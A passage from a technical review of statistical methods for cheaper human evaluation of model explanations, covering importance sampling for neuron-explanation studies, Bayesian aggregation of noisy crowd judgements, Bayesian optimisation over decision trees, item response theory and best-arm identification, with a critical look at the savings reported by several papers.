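For a fixed total, this is smallest when $n_g$ is proportional to $W_g\sqrt{r_g(1-r_g)}$, a rule statisticians call *optimal allocation*. This product is 0.0099 for the flagged group and 0.0313 for the rest, so 90 judgements divide into 22 and 68. The flagged photographs get about a quarter of the judgements, although they make up only 2% of the pool.

If people answer correctly, the standard error of the estimated prevalence falls from 1.05 percentage points under random selection to 0.43. The variance falls about 5.8-fold, so random selection would need about 520 judgements to be as precise. If the program instead drew each photograph separately, with the best probability for its group, the variance would fall only about 5.2-fold, because the number from each group would vary by chance.

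About three quarters of the remaining variance comes from the lizards that the machine rater missed. The 68 unflagged photographs include one of these only about 7% of the time, so the estimate is usually close to 0.9% but jumps to about 2.3% when a missed lizard turns up. When all 68 answers are "no", there is no variation among them, and the usual calculation understates the standard error, giving about 0.21 points instead of 0.43.

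The researcher can't tell how many lizards the machine missed without judging some unflagged photographs. Leaving out all the unflagged photographs would reduce the typical error to about 0.15 points in this example, but only because the missed lizards are 0.1% of the pool. If the machine had missed half of the lizards, the estimate would be half the true value, and judging more flagged photographs wouldn't correct it.

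The gains are much smaller when the outcome is common, as it is in most forward simulation studies. If people predict the model correctly on 95% of one half of the pool and 50% of the other half, optimal allocation cuts the variance by a factor of only about 1.5, even if the researcher knows which half each input belongs to. Most of that reduction comes from drawing a fixed number of inputs from each half, rather than from showing the harder half more often.

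### From the strongest activations to the whole pool

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to compare explanations of neurons in image classifiers. It is the conference version of the 2025 preprint that is the source for the payment of \$0.004 per judgement.

Earlier crowdsourced studies typically showed people only the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly. This measures *recall*, the share of activating inputs that contain the concept, but leaves out weaker activations. As with the imaginary pet neuron, an explanation that is too broad also gets the same score as the correct one.

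The study therefore scores an explanation by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept over the whole pool:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar a_i\,\bar c_i.$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the activation on input $i$, and $\bar c_i$ is whether the concept is present (1 or 0), each after subtracting its mean over the pool and dividing by its standard deviation. If we add four pictures without animals to the pet neuron's pool of six, "pet" has a correlation of 1, "dog" 0.76 and "animal" 0.53, so the narrower and broader explanations both score lower than "pet".

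Computing the activations for every photograph costs almost nothing, but people have to provide the concept labels. The pool was the 50,000-image validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that labelling all of them would cost about \$600 for one explanation of one neuron, and up to a million dollars for a few thousand neurons.

### Sampling guided by SigLIP

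The correlation is an average of products, so the rule for the best probabilities applies with $h = \bar a\,\bar c$. The ideal sample draws each photograph with probability proportional to $|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|$. If 1% of the photographs in the pool contain a lizard, $\bar c_i$ is about 9.95 for those photographs and −0.10 for the rest. Among photographs with equally strong activations, the ideal sample would therefore draw each one with a lizard 99 times as often as each one without.

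Since nobody knows the labels before the study, the program replaces them with predictions from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image. It then mixes the resulting probabilities with plain random selection:

$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x).$$

This method is called model-guided importance sampling. The random fifth limits the damage from SigLIP's mistakes by giving every photograph at least a fifth of its normal chance of appearing, so no answer can have a weight above 5. Otherwise, a lizard to which SigLIP gave almost no chance of selection could enter the sample with a weight in the hundreds and determine the result by itself. At worst, when the guidance is useless and the correlation is small, the variance can be roughly five times that of random selection. In simulations, the random fifth also reduced the average error by around 10%.

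Researchers who have no suitable machine rater can use the activations alone. In the same simulations, sampling in proportion to the square of $\bar a_i$, with a fifth of the inputs again chosen at random, did worse than sampling guided by SigLIP but much better than random selection. This option matters for sparse autoencoder features because their activations are easy to compute even when no model can reliably judge whether a text fits the explanation.

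The weighted estimate of the correlation is only approximately unbiased, although *Beyond Top Activations* describes it as unbiased. The proof of unbiasedness covers an average of quantities that don't depend on the sample. But the program standardises the labels using their mean and standard deviation over the pool, which it has to estimate from the same judgements. Dividing by an estimate creates a bias even when the estimate is right on average. If the true variance is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, dividing by its square root gives a result about 12% too high on average.

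The estimate is still *consistent*: given error-free labels, it approaches the true correlation as the sample grows. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ and the random error in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so in a large sample the bias is the smaller problem. A researcher can also reduce the number of estimated quantities. The formula that Oikarinen and colleagues gave in the 2025 preprint estimates the mean and standard deviation of the activations from the sample, although a program can calculate both exactly from the whole pool. With exact values, the standardised activations average zero and the correlation becomes

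$$\rho = \frac{\sum_x p(x)\,\bar a(x)\,c(x)}{\sigma_c},$$

where $c(x)$ is the unstandardised label and $\sigma_c$ its standard deviation. Importance sampling estimates the numerator without bias, and only the division by an estimated $\sigma_c$ remains approximate.

### Combining judgements that are often wrong

The paid raters took about 15 seconds to judge 15 photographs, or about a second each. The study estimated their error rate at about 23%, even though every rater had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. The preprint's figure of 13% came from a smaller test on five neurons with clear concepts such as lizards.

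When a concept is rare, errors at this rate can produce far more false marks than correct ones. Suppose 500 of 50,000 photographs (1%) show a lizard. With one judgement per photograph and a 23% error rate whether or not a lizard is present, people would correctly mark 385 photographs and wrongly mark 11,385. Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem, because its weights restore the influence of photographs without lizards, including the false marks on them.

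The researcher can collect several judgements per photograph and combine them. A majority vote is the simplest way, but it ignores how rare the concept is. The study's alternative, Bayesian rating aggregation, replaces the vote with a posterior probability that the concept is present. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability for the photograph, $\eta$ the error rate and $k$ the number of "yes" answers among $m$ judgements. The combined label is

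$$\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}.$$

The prior can be 0.05 for every photograph, which the study calls the uniform prior, or it can be SigLIP's probability that the photograph shows the concept. The table gives the results for three judgements and an error rate of 23%.

| "Yes" answers | Majority vote | Uniform prior of 0.05 | SigLIP prior of 0.01 | SigLIP prior of 0.9 |
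|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.19 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.73 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.997 |

With the uniform prior, two "yes" answers out of three still give a low label, because for a rare concept they are more likely to be two mistakes than two correct answers. With the SigLIP prior, SigLIP's probability can outweigh people's answers. For example, the label is only 0.27 when all three people see a lizard but SigLIP gave it a probability of 0.01, and it is 0.73 when only one of the three sees a lizard but SigLIP gave it 0.9.

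Aggregating judgements can raise scores considerably, but noise still keeps them below their true values. Suppose an explanation has a true correlation of 0.5 and its concept appears in 1% of the pool. If people judged every photograph and were equally likely to err on each one, the measured correlation would be about 0.06 with single judgements, 0.10 with a majority vote of three and 0.18 with the uniform prior. Real errors should lower the correlation less, because people rarely confuse things that look very different. Still, a low score in such a study can reflect noisy judgements as well as a poor explanation.

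The formula assumes that everyone makes independent errors at the same rate on every photograph, but the study's data contradict this. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.395 in the validation test, while independent errors at a uniform rate of 23% can't produce a kappa above about 0.29. The raters probably agreed more than this because their errors clustered on ambiguous photographs or questionable ImageNet labels. On those photographs, a second and third judgement add less information than the formula assumes. The researchers also tried a version in which the error rate differs between photographs, but it did slightly worse than the simple one.

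Agreement was lower still in the main study, at 0.274 for one classifier and 0.191 for the other. Some explanations in that study were hard to judge, such as "Undetermined Selectivity". Three of the paper's authors reached 0.774 on the validation photographs, so better raters could make a large difference.

### How much the method saves

To measure the savings, the researchers needed cases where the true correlation was known, so they took neurons from ResNet-50, an image classifier, and gave each an ImageNet category as its explanation. They could then calculate the true correlation from ImageNet's labels for all 50,000 photographs. They measured error as the average difference between the estimated and true correlations, as a percentage of the true one.

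In one simulation with these labels and 180 photographs per neuron, the benefit of guided sampling depended heavily on how well SigLIP recognised the neuron's category. For the 1,059 neurons whose category it recognised almost perfectly, the average error was 9% with guided sampling and 68% with random selection. For the 217 neurons on which SigLIP did little better than chance or worse, the average error was 27% with either method. Across all 2,048 neurons, it was about 18% with guided sampling and 55% with random selection. Since the error from random selection shrinks with the square root of the sample size, random selection would need roughly ten times as many photographs to match guided sampling.

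The test with real people covered ten neurons, with 600 photographs per neuron and nine judgements per photograph. The researchers could draw smaller samples from these 54,000 judgements to see how the error depends on the budget. As in the simulation, guided sampling and Bayesian aggregation together did far better than either alone. At the budget of the main study, the expected error was about 25% with the uniform prior and 20% with the SigLIP prior. The best number of judgements per photograph rose with the budget.

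In their abstract for CVPR, a computer vision conference, Oikarinen and colleagues report that their method cuts the number of inputs by a factor of about 13, judgements per input by a factor of 3 and total cost by a factor of 40. A separate comparison of sampling strategies in the paper puts the factor for inputs at about 15. Most of the total saving comes from sampling. In a simulation with 23% errors, random selection with a majority vote needed 40 times as many judgements as the full method, and random selection with Bayesian aggregation still needed 25 times as many.

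These savings are much smaller than those first announced. In the June 2025 preprint, Oikarinen and colleagues claimed savings of about 30 times from sampling, 5 times from aggregation and 150 times overall. Their workshop poster put the total at about 60 times. The harder validation test may explain part of the drop. The preprint and the conference version are both still in circulation, so it helps to check which one a copy is before quoting its savings. The preprint is titled *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* and gives an error rate of 13%, while the conference version has the new title and gives 23%.

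Even the lower figures may be optimistic for other studies. The tests used ImageNet categories, which SigLIP recognises well, but explanation methods also produce phrases such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature". The researchers didn't report how well SigLIP recognises such phrases. If it recognises them poorly, the results for the 217 difficult neurons are the better guide to the savings from sampling.

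### Which explanation method won

The main study compared five methods on 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from ViT-B-16, an image classifier with a different architecture. Each of the 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs received three judgements on each of 180 photographs. The study cost \$2,160, or \$2.16 per pair. Random selection with majority voting would have cost an estimated \$90,000 for the same accuracy.

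Linear explanations describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three times "dog" plus two times "cat", but in this study they could use only one concept. CLIP-Dissect matches a neuron's activations to concepts using CLIP, another image-text model. INVERT chooses from the labels of a dataset. Describe-and-Dissect has a language model describe the photographs that activate the neuron most, and MAIA gives a language model tools to run its own experiments on the neuron. The table shows the average correlations, with standard errors between 0.005 and 0.021.

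| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear explanations came first in every column. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to their being the only one of the five methods meant to explain the full range of activations. It suggests that the two methods based on language models did poorly because they use only strong activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of their descriptions varies more.

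However, the study has a circularity problem because it used SigLIP in nearly every step. The winning version of linear explanations learns its concepts from SigLIP's predictions. The study also used an automated evaluation with SigLIP to choose which methods people would test. It then used SigLIP to guide the choice of photographs and to set the prior for its headline results. If SigLIP tends to detect a concept where people don't, an explanation built on its predictions may look better than it is. The SigLIP models differed in size between these steps, but models from one family probably share many mistakes.

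The uniform prior provides a partial check, since it removes SigLIP from the aggregation. SigLIP still guides the sampling, but the weights correct for that. With this prior, the lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 0.045 to 0.024 on ResNet-50 and from 0.088 to 0.008 on ViT-B-16. Neither of these smaller leads is statistically significant at the 5% level ($p$ = 0.06 and 0.43), but the leads over the other three methods are. So the winner keeps first place without the SigLIP prior, but people's judgements alone don't establish that it is better than CLIP-Dissect. The order of the other methods is less stable. On ViT-B-16, MAIA moves from third place with the SigLIP prior to last with the uniform one.

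The significance tests treat the methods' scores as independent samples, although all five methods explained the same neurons. Some neurons are hard for every method, and comparing the methods neuron by neuron would cancel out that shared difficulty. This paired test might settle the comparison with CLIP-Dissect without new judgements.

Two other results support ranking linear explanations first. They also came first in the preprint, which used two judgements on each of 90 photographs, although their score on ResNet-50 with a uniform prior was 0.178 there instead of 0.126. The researchers also ran a test without raters, using the explanations to find ResNet-50 neurons that could recognise categories from other image collections. The neurons found through linear explanations did best on all three collections, but their lead over CLIP-Dissect was small on two and almost zero on the third. Oikarinen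 and Weng, who co-wrote the paper, had developed both linear explanations and CLIP-Dissect.

The researchers could have checked this more directly by including in the human study another version of linear explanations, which learns from ImageNet's labels instead of SigLIP's predictions. In the automated evaluation, this version scored 0.179 on ResNet-50 and 0.270, the second-best score, on ViT-B-16. If people had rated it as highly as the SigLIP version, the advantage of linear explanations could not have come from sharing SigLIP's mistakes.

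## Finding the best model or explanation method

The comparison of five methods for explaining neurons collected as many judgements on the lowest-scoring method as on the highest-scoring one. A researcher who only wants to find the best method can drop clearly worse candidates early. If people predict a model correctly 80% of the time with one explanation and 40% of the time with another, about 25 judgements on each are usually enough to rule out the worse one. The researcher can use the remaining judgements to compare candidates that are hard to tell apart, on inputs that help to separate them.

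### The same inputs for every candidate

Suppose each of two explanations has an average score that varies across inputs with variance 0.09, the value of $v_{\text{input}}$ in the earlier example. If the researcher draws a separate set of $n$ inputs for each explanation, the variances add up, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of $0.18/n$. If both explanations get the same $n$ inputs, the variance is

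$$\frac{v + v - 2\rho v}{n} = \frac{2v(1-\rho)}{n},$$

where $v$ is the variance for each explanation and $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores on the same input. With $\rho = 0.7$ this is $0.054/n$, so the *paired comparison* needs only 30% as many inputs for the same precision. The correlation is positive when an input that is hard with one explanation also tends to be hard with the other.

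Researchers who test language models on shared sets of questions also use paired comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the reduction in variance "free" and gives an example in which pairing lowers variance by a third, which corresponds to a correlation of 1/3 between the two models' scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general.

Pairing helps less with human judgements, because it doesn't remove the noise in individual answers. With $v_{\text{noise}} = 0.16$ and one judgement per input for each explanation, noise adds $0.32/n$ to both variances. Pairing then lowers the total from $0.50/n$ to $0.374/n$, about a quarter. With five judgements per input for each explanation, it lowers the total from $0.244/n$ to $0.118/n$, about half.

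Differences between people also cancel out if everyone judges both explanations. The researcher can divide the inputs into two halves so that nobody sees an input twice and remembers it. One group sees the first half with explanation A and the second half with explanation B, and another group sees the reverse. This works only if learning one explanation doesn't change how people use the other.

Comparing more than two candidates raises the risk that a difference will look significant by chance. Five candidates make ten pairs. If all five were equally good and the ten tests were independent, at least one difference would be significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497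 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking are reliable only if the analysis compares the models question by question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

### A search among 500 decision trees

A researcher who is choosing a model rather than an explanation may have hundreds of candidates, too many to test with people. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to search them with a few small user studies. It relies on *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a probability model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next candidate.

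They wanted a model $M$ that fits the data $X$ well and that people find easy to use. They wrote this as maximising $p(X \mid M)\,p(M)$, where $p(X \mid M)$ measures the fit and the prior $p(M)$ measures interpretability. The fit is quick to compute, but measuring interpretability takes a user study, so the search has two stages.

In the first stage, a program trains many models and keeps those above an accuracy threshold. Most of the models were decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions about the input's features. The program trained 500 trees on each of three data sets, with randomly chosen settings such as the maximum depth. One data set was about whether mushrooms are edible, another was about whether people in a census earn more than \$50,000 a year, and the third was synthetic. The thresholds were 95% for mushrooms and 80% for the census, slightly below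 the best accuracy trees could reach, so that the models it kept would be varied.

In the second stage, people use some of these models in forward simulation. The score for input $x$ and model $M$ is

$$\max\big(0,\; t_{\max} - \bar t(x, M)\big),$$

where $\bar t(x, M)$ is people's mean response time and $t_{\max}$ is a cap that excludes outliers. The prior $p(M)$ is proportional to the average of this score over the pool, which a study estimates from a sample of inputs. The score leaves out whether the answers are right, so a tree that people misread quickly would do well. In the experiments, people's accuracy was always above 85%.

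Nobody can trace a neural network's prediction by hand, so Lage and colleagues proposed fitting a small decision tree to the network's outputs around each input, much as LIME fits a linear model, and asking people to use that tree. If the network gives nearly the same answer all around an input, there is no local tree to fit, and the input gets the maximum score without any human judgement. People judge only the remaining inputs, which lie near the boundary between two of the network's answers. This saves judgements but gives up the paired comparison, because those inputs differ from one network to another.

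### Choosing the next model to test

Like Houlsby and colleagues' method, the search uses a Gaussian process, but over models instead of inputs. It assumes that similar models have similar response times. Two trees count as similar if the same features have similar importance in both.

Suppose that, before any study, the researcher expects every tree to take 24 seconds, with a standard deviation of 4. A study then finds a mean time of $t$ for one tree. If measurement error is negligible, an untested tree whose time has correlation $\rho$ with the tested one now has an expected time $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of

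$$\mu = 24 + \rho\,(t - 24), \qquad \sigma = 4\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}.$$

The acquisition function is the lower confidence bound $\mu - \kappa\sigma$, and the program picks the tree with the lowest bound. Lage and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1. The table shows the bounds, in seconds, for three untested trees after a fast first result and after a slow one.

| Correlation with the tested tree | $\sigma$ | Bound if the tested tree took 18 s | Bound if it took 30 s |
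|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 16.8 | 26.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 20 | 20 |

After a fast result, the program tests a similar tree, and after a slow one it tests an unrelated tree. A rule that maximised expected information gain about all the response times would pick the unrelated tree in both cases, because its response time is the most uncertain. That rule would be good for learning every tree's response time, but it would use judgements on trees that are probably slow.

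Two choices may have weakened the search. The similarity measure ignores tree size, so a small tree and a large one can count as nearly identical if they rely on the same features. Lage and colleagues suggest better similarity measures as future work. The process also made almost no allowance for measurement error, although each mean response time in the human studies came from only seven to nine people. The search could therefore have favoured trees similar to one that got fast responses by chance.

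### Simulations with proxies

Lage and colleagues first ran the search without people, using four proxies in place of response time. The proxies were the average number of steps from the top of the tree to a prediction, the average number of distinct features along that path, the number of nodes in the tree and the number of features it uses. For neural networks, trained on a forest-cover data set, they computed the proxies on the local trees.

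In one simulation, one proxy served as the true measure of interpretability. The best model by that proxy sometimes ranked far down the list by another. If path length determines how easy a tree is for people, a researcher who picks the tree with the fewest nodes could therefore miss the easiest one.

In a second simulation, the right proxy computed on only a small sample of inputs could rank the best model more accurately than the wrong proxy computed on 1,000. This held on all the data sets, although the neural networks needed more inputs. It suggests that a rough measurement of the right quantity can be better than a precise measurement of something else. But the only error in the simulation came from sampling the inputs. Human response times are also noisy, so a real study would need more judgements than the simulation implies.

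The third simulation tested the search over 100 runs, each evaluating ten models. The search found better-ranked models than ten random draws did, for every proxy and on all three data sets in the comparison. Ten random draws are a reasonable baseline because the best of ten models drawn from 500 ranks about 46th on average if there are no ties, which is in the top tenth.

### Two runs with people

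The human experiments used the decision trees for the census and mushroom data. The participants were graduate students and postdocs in machine learning, seven for the census and nine for the mushrooms. In each of ten rounds, every participant answered eight questions about the same tree, and the program used their mean response time to choose the tree for the next round. The questions used the same inputs for every participant and every tree. Each run ended with two more quizzes, on trees that scored best on particular proxies. Excluding these quizzes, participants made about 560 judgements for the census and 720 for the mushrooms.

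Mean response times fell over the ten rounds in both runs, to about the same level as for the trees chosen by proxy. Although the search had no access to the proxies, it moved towards trees with few nodes and short paths on the mushroom data, and towards trees with few features on the census data. Lage and colleagues take this as a sign that what makes a tree interpretable depends on the data. However, none of the differences was statistically significant.

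The study also didn't have the same people work through randomly chosen trees for comparison, so some of the fall in response times could come from practice. Lage and colleagues checked this by having one person take the same quiz ten times. That person became about two seconds faster, which they considered small compared with the differences between trees, but one person's result can't show how much nine others improved. The only evidence that the search does better than random selection therefore comes from the simulations.

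Lage and colleagues originally planned to recruit participants on Mechanical Turk. The search chooses each tree only after the previous one has been tested, and it would have been hard to bring the same workers back, so every tree would have needed new people. In a pilot, 33 people answered 16 questions about a tree with medium-length paths, and 24 others did the same for a tree with long paths. The mean time was 31.6 seconds for the medium-length paths and 30.9 seconds for the long ones, with standard errors of about 3.0 and 2.3, so the pilot didn't show which tree was faster to use.

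Given these standard errors, reducing the standard error of the difference to one second would take about 420 people per tree, or roughly \$850 at the pilot's rate of \$2 each. Even with samples as small as the pilot's, a full search would have cost around \$1,000. Lage and colleagues gave up the plan and used a small group who stayed for the whole run, because a slow reader then raises the times for every tree equally. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), on which they based their task, had recruited 100 people for each of its six experiments.

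### Later searches guided by people

Lage and colleagues left the choice of inputs to future work, and suggested that choosing them better could make the scores less noisy. The closest follow-ups developed other parts of the search. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) first uses Bayesian optimisation to find the most accurate classifiers, then uses a pathologist's assessment to guide the rest of the search.

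*Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) replaced timed quizzes with a much quicker judgement. While a program gradually improves a population of formulas, a person looks at two at a time and clicks on the more interpretable one. A neural network learns from these clicks to predict which formulas this person finds interpretable, and the program uses its predictions to search for accurate formulas that the person is likely to find interpretable. For each formula, the program makes ten predictions with parts of the network randomly switched off, then shows the person the formulas whose predictions vary most.

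Sixty-one engineering students used the system for about ten minutes per run, on data about house prices and credit risk. They then chose between formulas from their own run and similarly accurate ones from runs that minimised the formula's size or maximised an older estimate of interpretability. The method made no real difference for simple formulas. For more complex ones, the students' own formulas had an advantage of about 10 to 15% over formulas from the older estimate. Compared with formulas from the size-minimising runs, they had a 20% advantage on the housing data but a disadvantage of about 7% on the credit data.

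Virgolin and colleagues call the preference moderate and note that the students didn't know what the variables meant. The students also only said which formula looked more interpretable, without having to predict its output. The study tested the benefit of choosing uncertain formulas only with a simulated user. Learning each person's taste may not have been necessary, since the students' rankings of formulas were on average quite similar.

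### Inputs on which the candidates differ

The inputs that best separate two explanations are those on which the explanations lead people to different answers, such as the picture of the bear for "pet" and "animal". Suppose explanations A and B imply different outputs for 10% of the pool, and people always answer as the explanation they see implies. Suppose also that on those inputs the model agrees with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time. Over the whole pool, people then score 4 percentage points higher with A. With $n$ random inputs, the variance of the estimated difference is $(0.1 - 0.04^2)/n \approx 0.098/n$. If the researcher instead draws all $n$ inputs from the 10% and multiplies the measured difference by 0.1, the variance is $0.1^2 \times (1 - 0.4^2)/n = 0.0084/n$, so the same precision takes about a twelfth as many inputs.

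A researcher who only wants to know which explanation is better can skip the multiplication, because the better one on these inputs is also better overall. This assumes that people do equally well with both explanations on the other 90%. If explanation B is long and people make mistakes following it, they may do worse with it on inputs where both explanations imply the same answer. A small random sample from the 90% would reveal a large difference of this kind.

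For the decision trees of Lage and colleagues, path length could play a similar role. If two trees each take three steps to reach a prediction for a mushroom, people's response times will probably be similar. A mushroom that takes two steps in one tree and seven in the other would be more informative. The researcher would choose inputs by path length but still score the trees by people's response times. Because the chosen inputs would exaggerate the difference between the trees, the researcher would have to weight the results before estimating that difference.

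### Difficulty and discrimination

With many candidates, some method has to decide which inputs separate them best as a group. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for designing tests, provides one. Gautheron and colleagues used its simplest form, in which a question has only a difficulty. A fuller version sets the probability that candidate $m$ succeeds on item $x$ at

$$\frac{c_x}{1 + e^{-a_x(\theta_m - b_x)}}.$$

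Here $\theta_m$ is the candidate's ability and $b_x$ is the item's difficulty. The *discrimination* $a_x$ measures how sharply success rises with ability. The maximum $c_x$ is below 1 for items that even the best candidate often fails, such as an ambiguous photograph. The candidates are students in a school test, but in an interpretability study they could be explanations, whose ability is how well they help people predict the model.

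The table compares two explanations, with abilities 0 and 1, on three kinds of input, all with $c_x = 1$. The last column gives how many judgements each explanation needs for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

| Input | Success with the worse explanation | Success with the better explanation | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy ($b = -3$, $a = 1$) | 95% | 98% | 290 |
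| Medium difficulty ($b = 0.5$, $a = 1$) | 38% | 62% | 31 |
| Medium difficulty, high discrimination ($b = 0.5$, $a = 3$) | 18% | 82% | 3 |

The most useful inputs have high discrimination and a difficulty close to the candidates' abilities. The researcher has to estimate these numbers from earlier answers to the same inputs, but a new human study doesn't have any yet. The researcher could instead fit the item response model to automatic scores.

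### Choosing texts for human evaluation

Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, tested this substitute and several alternatives on systems that generate text. Each year, a conference on machine translation asks people to rate translations from many systems and ranks the systems by those ratings. Zouhar and colleagues looked for a small set of source texts that would give nearly the same ranking as the full set. They had human ratings of all the translations from past years, so they could test a selection rule by looking up the ratings for the texts it selected.

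Each rule gives every text a score and takes the texts with the highest scores. Four of the five rules use an automatic metric, a program that predicts how people would rate a translation:

- *Difficulty* picks texts on which the systems get low metric scores on average.
- *Variance* picks texts on which the systems' metric scores differ most.
- *Consistency* picks texts on which the metric ranks the systems in nearly the same order as it does over the whole set.
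- *Output diversity* picks texts for which the systems produce the most dissimilar outputs, and needs no metric.
- *Item response* fits the model above to the metric scores and picks texts with a large product of difficulty and discrimination.

They compared rankings using soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, this measure takes two $p$-values for the claim that one system is better than the other, one from the full set and one from the selected texts. The score for the pair is 1 minus the absolute difference between the $p$-values, and the measure averages these scores over all pairs. If the $p$-value is 0.02 on the full set and 0.10 on the selected texts, the pair scores 0.92. The measure therefore reflects both the order of the systems and how strongly the data support it.

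The table shows how many texts each rule needed to match random selection, as a percentage of the number that random selection used. The translation results come from nine language pairs in 2023, and the summarisation results from a collection of 100 items.

| Rule | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 85.0% | 73.7% |
| Variance | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Consistency | 71.4% | 70.6% |
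| Output diversity | 76.8% | 88.7% |
| Item response | 87.2% | 99.5% |

With the consistency rule, about 70 chosen texts were as good as 100 random ones. The paper's abstract describes this as matching the entire data set with about 70% of the data, but the comparison is with a random subset. Item response theory saved little on translation and almost nothing on summarisation. On the translation data, picking texts by difficulty alone or by discrimination alone gave a less accurate ranking than picking them at random.

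Random selection was a strong baseline throughout. For the 2023 translations, its soft pairwise accuracy averaged 91.6%, compared with 93.4% for the consistency rule. On German-to-English translation in 2022, random selection beat all five rules. A researcher who only wants to find the best system needs the selected texts to produce the same top system as the full set. They did so 94.6% of the time with random selection and 96.4% with the consistency rule.

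The rules score each text separately, so nothing prevents them from picking texts that repeat one another. Zouhar and colleagues tried to account for this in preliminary experiments, but it didn't improve the results. One method that grouped similar source texts and took one from each group reached 92.3%, which was better than random selection but worse than the consistency rule. In BatchBALD, by contrast, ignoring repetition made selection worse than random. The results probably differ because BatchBALD's test used a pool full of near-copies, while translation sets contain few. Each text in a translation set is also used to compare the same systems, so a second similar text still helps to average out the noise.

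Good selection depends on a good metric. Metrics that only count matching words or letters did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse, while better metrics gave larger savings. When Zouhar and colleagues let the consistency rule use the human ratings, which a real study wouldn't have in advance, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 96.2%. If one system makes a kind of mistake that the metric misses, the rules may also leave out the texts where people would have noticed it.

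Texts with low metric scores tended to take people longer to rate, so a rule that picks difficult texts can reduce the number of ratings without reducing the time they take. Zouhar and colleagues advise against that rule and tested selection methods that limit the total estimated rating time instead of the number of texts.

All five rules estimated the systems' average scores less accurately than random selection did. The average error was 0.008 with random selection and 0.028 to 0.055 with the rules. A set chosen to rank the systems is therefore unsuitable for reporting how good they are, unless the researcher can correct for the selection.

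### From translations to explanations

An explanation study has the same structure when the researcher wants to rank several explanation methods that cover the same inputs. The rule based on output diversity would be the easiest to adapt. If a program can work out which model output each explanation implies, the researcher can choose inputs on which the explanations imply different outputs. This works for rules and short formulas but is harder for highlighted words or example images, which don't imply one particular output.

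The other four rules need an automatic score for every explanation on every input. Translation researchers have spent years training metrics on human ratings, but no metric for explanations is as well tested. *ConSim* (2025) proposes a possible source of scores by replacing the participant in forward simulation with a language model. The language model receives the explanation and some examples of the explained model's predictions, then predicts that model's output for new inputs. These scores could guide the choice of inputs only if the inputs that are hard for people are also hard for the language model.

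A rater can compare translations from several systems side by side, but in forward simulation, someone who has worked out the answer with one explanation can't approach the same input afresh with another. The researcher has to use different people or different inputs for each explanation, and the resulting noise could hide a saving of 30%. Zouhar and colleagues also used only existing ratings, so their results don't show how participants would react to a test made up entirely of selected inputs.

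### Dividing judgements among candidates

After choosing inputs, a study must still decide how many judgements to collect for each candidate model or explanation method. *Best-arm identification* is the theory of finding the best of several options from noisy trials. The name comes from the "arms" of slot machines with unknown payouts. Some methods try to give the most reliable answer from a fixed number of trials, while others try to reach a required level of confidence in as few trials as possible.

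*Sequential halving* is a simple method for a fixed budget. It divides the budget into equal rounds, splits each round evenly among the remaining candidates and drops the worse half after each round. Suppose there are five explanations, with which people predict a model correctly 80%, 75%, 60%, 55% and 50% of the time, and a budget of 600 judgements. With three rounds of 200, each explanation first gets 40 judgements, the best three then get about 67 more each, and the final two get another 100 each. These two receive about 207 judgements each in total, compared with 120 under an even split.

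If the judgements are independent, splitting them evenly among the candidates picks the best explanation about 82% of the time, and sequential halving does so about 89% of the time. An even split would need roughly 1,030 judgements to reach 89%. The gain from sequential halving is larger when there are more weak candidates, and it disappears when all the candidates are nearly equal. Sequential halving suits crowdsourcing because it works in rounds. In each round, every remaining candidate can get the same new inputs, which keeps the comparison paired.

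Sequential halving evaluates each candidate using only that candidate's own results. With 500 decision trees and a budget of ten small studies, it couldn't test each tree once. Bayesian optimisation can work with so few studies because it uses the result for one tree to predict the results for similar ones. This helps only if the similarity measure is good.

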